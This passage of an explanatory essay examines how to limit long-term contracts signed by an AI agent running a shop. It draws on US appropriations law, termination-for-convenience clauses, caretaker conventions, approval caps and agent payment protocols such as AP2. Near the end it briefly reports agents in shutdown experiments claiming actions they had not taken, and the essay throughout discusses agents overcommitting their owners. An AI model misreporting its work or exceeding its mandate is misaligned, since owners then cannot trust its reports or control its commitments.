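The US Congress gives most federal agencies their money a year at a time. Under the Antideficiency Act, as it now appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, an official may not take on an obligation larger than the amount available for it. An official also may not sign a contract to pay money before Congress has provided it, unless another law allows this. *Antideficiency Act Background*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office, traces the Act to "various abuses". In the nineteenth century, some agencies spent a year's money in a few months and then went back to Congress with bills that it could hardly refuse to pay.

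The Act controls officials mainly through the threat of punishment. Officials who breach it can be disciplined, and even dismissed, under a section reproduced in PEER's *Antideficiency Act* (2019), and a deliberate breach is a crime. A lack of money can also limit what the other side may claim. In *Leiter v. United States* (1926), a landlord had let property to the government for several years when Congress had provided rent for only one. The US Supreme Court held that the lease bound the government for that year alone. To continue it, officials needed new money and had to decide again to stay.

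American states and towns write the same result into their contracts. If a town leases a fire engine for seven years, the lease usually has a non-appropriation clause, which ends the lease without penalty if the council doesn't fund the next year's payments.

The shop's owner could give the agent a similar rule. The supply contract could run for up to 24 months but lapse at any review date unless the owner confirmed it in writing. The rule would need an exception for commitments whose dates the owner had already approved, as Congress makes exceptions for some contracts of up to five years. The owner can't enforce the rule by suspending the agent without pay, so they should build it into the tool the agent uses to sign contracts.

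The obvious danger is that a useful contract lapses because nobody renewed it. When Congress fails to provide money in time, much of the federal government closes, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025. Since 2019, the Act has required the government to pay the staff it sent home once the closure ends, so closing doesn't save their wages. If a shop's owner is on holiday on day 30, the shop could likewise run out of bread while still paying its assistant.

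A clause of this kind may also be hard to use. Lenders charge a town more when its lease has one, and towns rarely end a lease this way because they can expect a worse credit rating if they do.

Courts sometimes make an agency pay its suppliers even when it has run out of money. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), Native American tribes had contracts to run public services, and Congress had capped the total available for some of their costs at an amount that could pay any one tribe in full, but not all of them. The US Supreme Court held that the government owed each tribe the full amount, because a contractor can't be expected to know how much an agency has promised to everyone else. If the shop's owner gives the agent a $5,000 budget and it signs six contracts for $1,000 each, none of the suppliers has reason to notice that the agent has overspent.

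### Cancelling for convenience

Most US government contracts let the government cancel simply because it no longer wants the goods or services. Lawyers call this termination for convenience. The practice goes back to the end of the Civil War, when the Navy had ordered steam engines for ships it no longer needed.

The clauses are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. FAR's *Subpart 49.5* (2026), in force since March, sets out which version goes into which contract. The simplest version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (2016), is for services that need little preparation. It lets the government end the contract by written notice if that is in the government's interest, and pay only for services it has already received. Under the version for larger fixed-price contracts,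 the supplier can also recover its costs so far and a reasonable profit on the work it has done. Under both versions, the supplier can't recover the profits it expected from the rest of the contract.

The government is rewriting the FAR in plainer language. The new part on termination keeps the power to cancel for convenience, according to the law firm Crowell's comparison of the old and new texts.

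Such a clause would save the shop a lot, because the $7,200 that the supplier could claim for an early exit is entirely lost profit on future deliveries, which the federal clauses exclude. But the agent has to negotiate the clause each time, because no court would read it into a shop's contract. A federal agency gets the clause even if its officials forget to include it. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a court read it into an army housing contract that had left it out.

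An owner could tell the agent to sign only contracts with a sentence such as "The shop may cancel without charge by written notice up to seven days after any review date." The seven days give the owner time to read the records before deciding whether to cancel. Suppliers often send back their own standard terms in place of the buyer's, so the signing tool can check that the final document contains the sentence.

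A right to cancel can be so broad that the contract isn't binding. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a company its pest-control work at some housing sites, then gave the work to a cheaper source it had known about all along. The court refused to treat this as a cancellation for convenience, because a buyer who can drop a contract for any reason at any time has promised nothing. Later decisions narrowed that rule for the government. Private buyers can usually avoid the problem by giving some notice or by limiting the right to certain dates, as the shop's clause does.

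### The price of the right to cancel

Suppliers charge for the right to cancel. Suppose the shop's supplier offers 24 months at $1,000 a month with no right to cancel, or the same goods at $1,080 a month with the right to cancel for free at the first review. If the shop stays for the full term, that right costs it 24 × $80 = $1,920. If the owner cancels at the first review, they avoid the $7,200 they would otherwise owe.

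Let p be the chance that the owner leaves at the first review. The right is worth buying if

p × $7,200 > (1 − p) × $1,920

which is true when p is greater than 1,920 ÷ 9,120, or about 21%. An owner who sees a one-in-three chance of leaving should pay the extra $80. One who has run the shop for years and is only trying out a new manager probably shouldn't.

Here p is the chance that the owner will leave the supply contract, which may be much lower than the chance that they will end the agent's mandate. An owner who replaces the agent with a human manager still needs the supplies. If the agent has a 40% chance of failing, but the owner would close the shop in only a quarter of those cases, p is 10% and the right to leave costs more than it is worth.

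The 21% also depends on what the owner would lose without the right. The percentage is quite different under the other outcomes already worked out for the supply contract.

| If the trial fails and the shop has no right to cancel | Loss that the right avoids | The right pays if the chance of leaving exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The owner closes and the supplier can't resell the goods | $7,200 | 21% |
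| The owner stays open, losing $200 a month | $4,800 | 29% |
| The owner closes and the supplier resells each month's goods for $900 | $2,400 | 44% |
| The owner closes and the supplier finds a new customer after four months | $1,200 | 62% |

The second row is the most realistic for a shop whose supplier can't resell, because carrying on is cheaper than closing. But these sums count only the first review, so the right would be worth more if the extra $80 also bought a free exit at later reviews.

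Short contracts cost more, and here the extra cost isn't worth paying when p is below the figure in the table. An agent told to put a right to cancel in every contract would overpay for paper bags that the shop will need no matter who runs it. It would do better to get prices with and without the right to cancel and show them to the owner, who knows more than the agent about how likely the shop is to close.

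The price may also be negotiable. A supplier who expects one customer in ten to leave can cover its expected loss by charging the others about $33 a month more. It may want $80 because it suspects that customers who ask for an exit are likely to use it. A shop can reduce that suspicion by explaining that it asks every supplier for the same clause.

### Making the supplier check

If an agent breaks one of these rules, a supplier who didn't know about it can often still hold the shop to the contract through apparent authority. The US government can't be bound this way. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho applied to the corporation, a government body, to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they had sown 400 of those acres on land where winter wheat had failed. The agents assured them that the whole crop qualified, and the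 corporation accepted the application. After a drought destroyed most of the wheat, the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded land.

The farmers had never seen the regulations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. The corporation had published its regulations in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which by statute counted as notice to everybody. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that farmers can't be expected to keep up with such a long and dull publication. The Court has kept to the rule. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), it denied a retired welder six months of disability payments that he had lost by following an official's out-of-date advice.

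A private principal has no such journal, and a notice on the shop's website does little about suppliers who never look at it. Copying *Merrill* would also be harsh. Its rule protects taxpayers from careless officials, but a shop that profits from using an agent can more fairly bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. The owner would do better to tell each supplier about the limit before the supplier agrees to anything.

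Payment companies are building a way to do this. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a "mandate" is a signed digital record of what a user has allowed. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent that will shop alone first drafts a set of limits, which the user reads and approves on a screen that the AI model doesn't control. The agent then fills a basket, the seller signs a description of it, and the agent signs a final mandate for that basket. Before completing the sale, the seller must check the basket against the user's limits with ordinary code, not a language model.

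These mandates expire. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft for the same purpose, mandates for unsupervised shopping last from 24 hours to 30 days. A 30-day mandate that the owner signs on day 20 would run until day 50, so the owner should make every mandate expire on or before the review date.

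But the shop still owes its debts after the agent's permission to pay expires. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* cover who receives the money, how much, by what method, how often and on what dates. The limits on baskets in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* cover only which sellers and items the agent may choose. None of them limits how long a purchase binds the buyer. A 24-month contract with a first payment of $1,000 due on signing would satisfy a $1,000 limit. Once the mandate expired, the second payment would fail and the shop would be in arrears.

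AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, so someone could write one that rejects any contract running past a given date. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a seller whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as not met, and can then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. The new limit would therefore work even with sellers whose software doesn't support it, though at first nearly every purchase would need the user's direct approval. The developer should also make sure the agent always reveals this limit, since AP2 lets agents hide details that a seller doesn't need.

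This would answer much of the objection that third parties aren't bound by limits they don't know about. A supplier that has checked a mandate with an end date can hardly claim to have believed that the agent could sign for two years. But the protocol only covers purchases, so it would have covered at most one of the agent's four commitments on day 20, the supply contract. Nobody checks a payment mandate before accepting a job, reading a guarantee or believing a letter to a school. The IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft from September, isn't limited to payments and requires every authorisation to include a period of validity. But that period again applies to the agent's permission, not to what the agent signs.

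Some new protocols make recurring payments easier. Under MPP's *Subscription*, a buyer's software authorises a fixed amount once, and the seller can then collect it every billing period. In *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, Subscription Insider asks what will count as proof that the customer authorised such a purchase. The answer would be clear if sellers had to show the agent's owner's signature on both the price and the length of the subscription.

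These are early designs. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, announced in April that it would develop common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. The alliance could still add a limit on duration.

### Terms that tie the hands of a successor

Company law has a rule against directors restricting their successors. In 1998 Mentor Graphics tried to buy Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, against the wishes of Quickturn's board. Quickturn had a "poison pill", a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board switches it off. Mentor planned to have shareholders elect a new board that would switch it off. The existing directors then changed the pill so that a new board couldn't switch it off for six months if doing so would help a buyer like Mentor.

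In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the change. State law gives the board the power to manage the company, and the old directors had taken part of that power from the new directors for the time when the new directors would need it most.

A board can still sign long contracts under this rule. Two years earlier, in *Grimes v. Donald*, the same court had upheld an employment agreement that promised a chief executive a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his work. The payment might well discourage a later board from stepping in, but the court held that a business decision isn't improper just because it leaves the board less free in future. Delaware also relaxed its law in 2024, allowing companies to agree with their shareholders to restrict what the board may do.

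The equivalent for an AI agent is a ban on terms that become worse if the owner replaces it. A discount that lasts only while the shop uses one provider's agent would break this rule, but a two-year order for paper bags wouldn't. The ban would block few contracts, since few suppliers care who places the orders, and a program can check for violations by searching a contract for the names of the agent and its provider. The ban doesn't stop an agent from becoming hard to replace because it keeps poor records. It also doesn't help an owner who wants to close the shop, who would still be bound by contracts like the paper bag order.

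Governments near an election follow a broader rule. Australia's caretaker conventions apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear. During that time, ministers avoid major policy decisions, important appointments and large contracts that would commit the next government. If a contract can't wait, officials can consult the opposition or include a clause that lets the incoming government end it. British ministers also postpone decisions that a new government might disagree with, unless delay would waste money or harm the national interest.

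Courts won't enforce these conventions, and a government can sign a contract before they take effect. In September 2014 the Australian state of Victoria signed a contract for a toll road called the East West Link, about five weeks before its caretaker period. The opposition, which had promised to abandon the road, won the election and did so. The state paid the builders A$339 million to settle, and its auditor-general put the total cost of the project at more than A$1.1 billion.

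An agent that may not sign long contracts in the last week before a review could avoid the rule just as easily by signing them earlier. The shop's agent signed everything on day 20, before such a ban would have started. With reviews every 30 days, it makes more sense to treat the whole trial as a caretaker period. The agent would keep the shop stocked and staffed, and either leave large, lasting commitments to the owner or include an exit clause in them. The owner can relax the rule after renewing the agent's mandate a few times.

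### Approval above a cap

The owner could also let the agent sign freely up to a limit and approve anything above it. Section 188 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 sets a limit of this kind, requiring shareholders' approval before a company guarantees a director's employment for more than two years. Without approval, the guarantee is void to the extent that it breaks this rule, and the company can end the job on reasonable notice. Directors can't easily avoid the rule by signing a new two-year contract each year, because the law adds the time left on the old contract to the new one.

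Most principals can't void a contract like this. Directors are insiders who can look up the law, but an ordinary supplier doesn't know the shop's internal rules. The shop's cap therefore has to work before the agent signs, preferably in software. Desai and Riedl consider such technical limits arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent.

A cap needs a measure that a program can calculate, and the agent can only guess at the true exit cost. A simpler measure is the total of all payments still due after the review date, or the break fee if the contract states one. The supply contract counts as $24,000 by this measure, far more than the likely damages. This overestimate is useful because it gives the agent a reason to look for contracts with a stated break fee. The owner also needs a separate limit on duration, since a lifetime guarantee has no price to count.

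Small obligations can add up even if each is under the cap. If the cap is $500 per contract, an agent could sign 30 subscriptions that each cost $400 to leave, and the shop would have $12,000 of exit costs without the owner approving any of the subscriptions. A second cap of $2,000 on the total would stop the agent after the fifth subscription. The total is the right thing to limit because an owner who closes the shop has to leave all the contracts at once.

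Checking a total is harder than checking one contract. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Several purchases fit the budget, and then one more exceeds it, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In September 2026, EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework that would let sellers and banks check a shared record of what the consumer has allowed and how much of it the agent has used. The draft covers recurring purchases and running budgets. A similar record could track total exit costs, but somebody would have to enter each contract's terms.

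Approvals may become routine. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves that many is unlikely to read the next one closely. In Project Vend, the supervising agent also granted far more requests than it refused, so it is doubtful that replacing a tired human with a second copy of the same model would help.

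An agent should ask its owner for approval only when a contract exceeds the cap. An agent that places 200 orders a month might sign only three such contracts, and an owner can read three requests properly. Each request should give the end date, the cost of leaving at the next review and the price of a shorter contract. An owner who sees "24 months at $1,000, up to $7,200 to leave, or $1,080 with a free exit on day 30" has to choose between terms, while one who sees only "Approve supply contract?" is likely to say yes quickly. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't sign.

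Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that people may trust a system too much after it has worked well for a while. It leaves organisations to decide which contracts are long enough to need a checkpoint. No developer or regulator appears to have published a standard maximum length for an agent's commitments.

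### A list of open obligations

At each review, the owner should see a list of every unfinished commitment the agent has made for the shop. From 2003 to 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required most public companies to publish a similar list for investors, a table of their debts, leases and purchase commitments sorted by whether payment was due within one year, three years, five years or later. It dropped the requirement because most of the information appeared elsewhere in the companies' accounts. A shop owner still needs the list because a small shop's accounts usually show unpaid bills but not commitments such as the next 23 deliveries.

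For the shop on day 30, the list could look like this.

| Commitment | Ends | Likely cost if the shop closes now | Added cost if only the agent goes | What the owner can do today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies at $1,000 a month | After 24 deliveries | $7,200 if the supplier can't resell | None | Negotiate before the first delivery |
| Shop assistant at $4,000 a month | After 12 months | $12,000 if finding equal pay takes three months | None | Name a new supervisor |
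| Lifetime repair guarantee | No fixed date | About $60 a year for the 100 items sold | None if someone else arranges repairs | Withdraw it for new customers |
| School sponsorship | Next year | Up to $400 if the school has bought shirts | None | Write to the school |

One cost column covers closing the shop, and the other covers replacing the agent. The last column is the most urgent because three of the four commitments cost more to leave if the owner waits.

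An agent can draft the list, but the owner shouldn't rely on it alone. Luna forgot its own staff handbook, and some agents in the shutdown experiments claimed to have taken steps they hadn't. For purchases, AP2 provides an independent check. The seller has to return a signed receipt, which the agent stores with the mandate, and the companies that handle the payment also receive one. An owner could compare the agent's list with the payment company's receipts and ask about any that are missing from the list.

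A receipt identifies the order but has no field for when the obligation ends, so someone still has to read the contract. Promises leave no receipt. To find the guarantee and the sponsorship, the owner has to search the shop's website and the agent's sent mail, or have another program search them for words such as "lifetime", "guarantee" and "next year". Requiring the agent to register every promise before its email system sends it would shorten the search, but the agent might not recognise a friendly sentence to a school as a promise.
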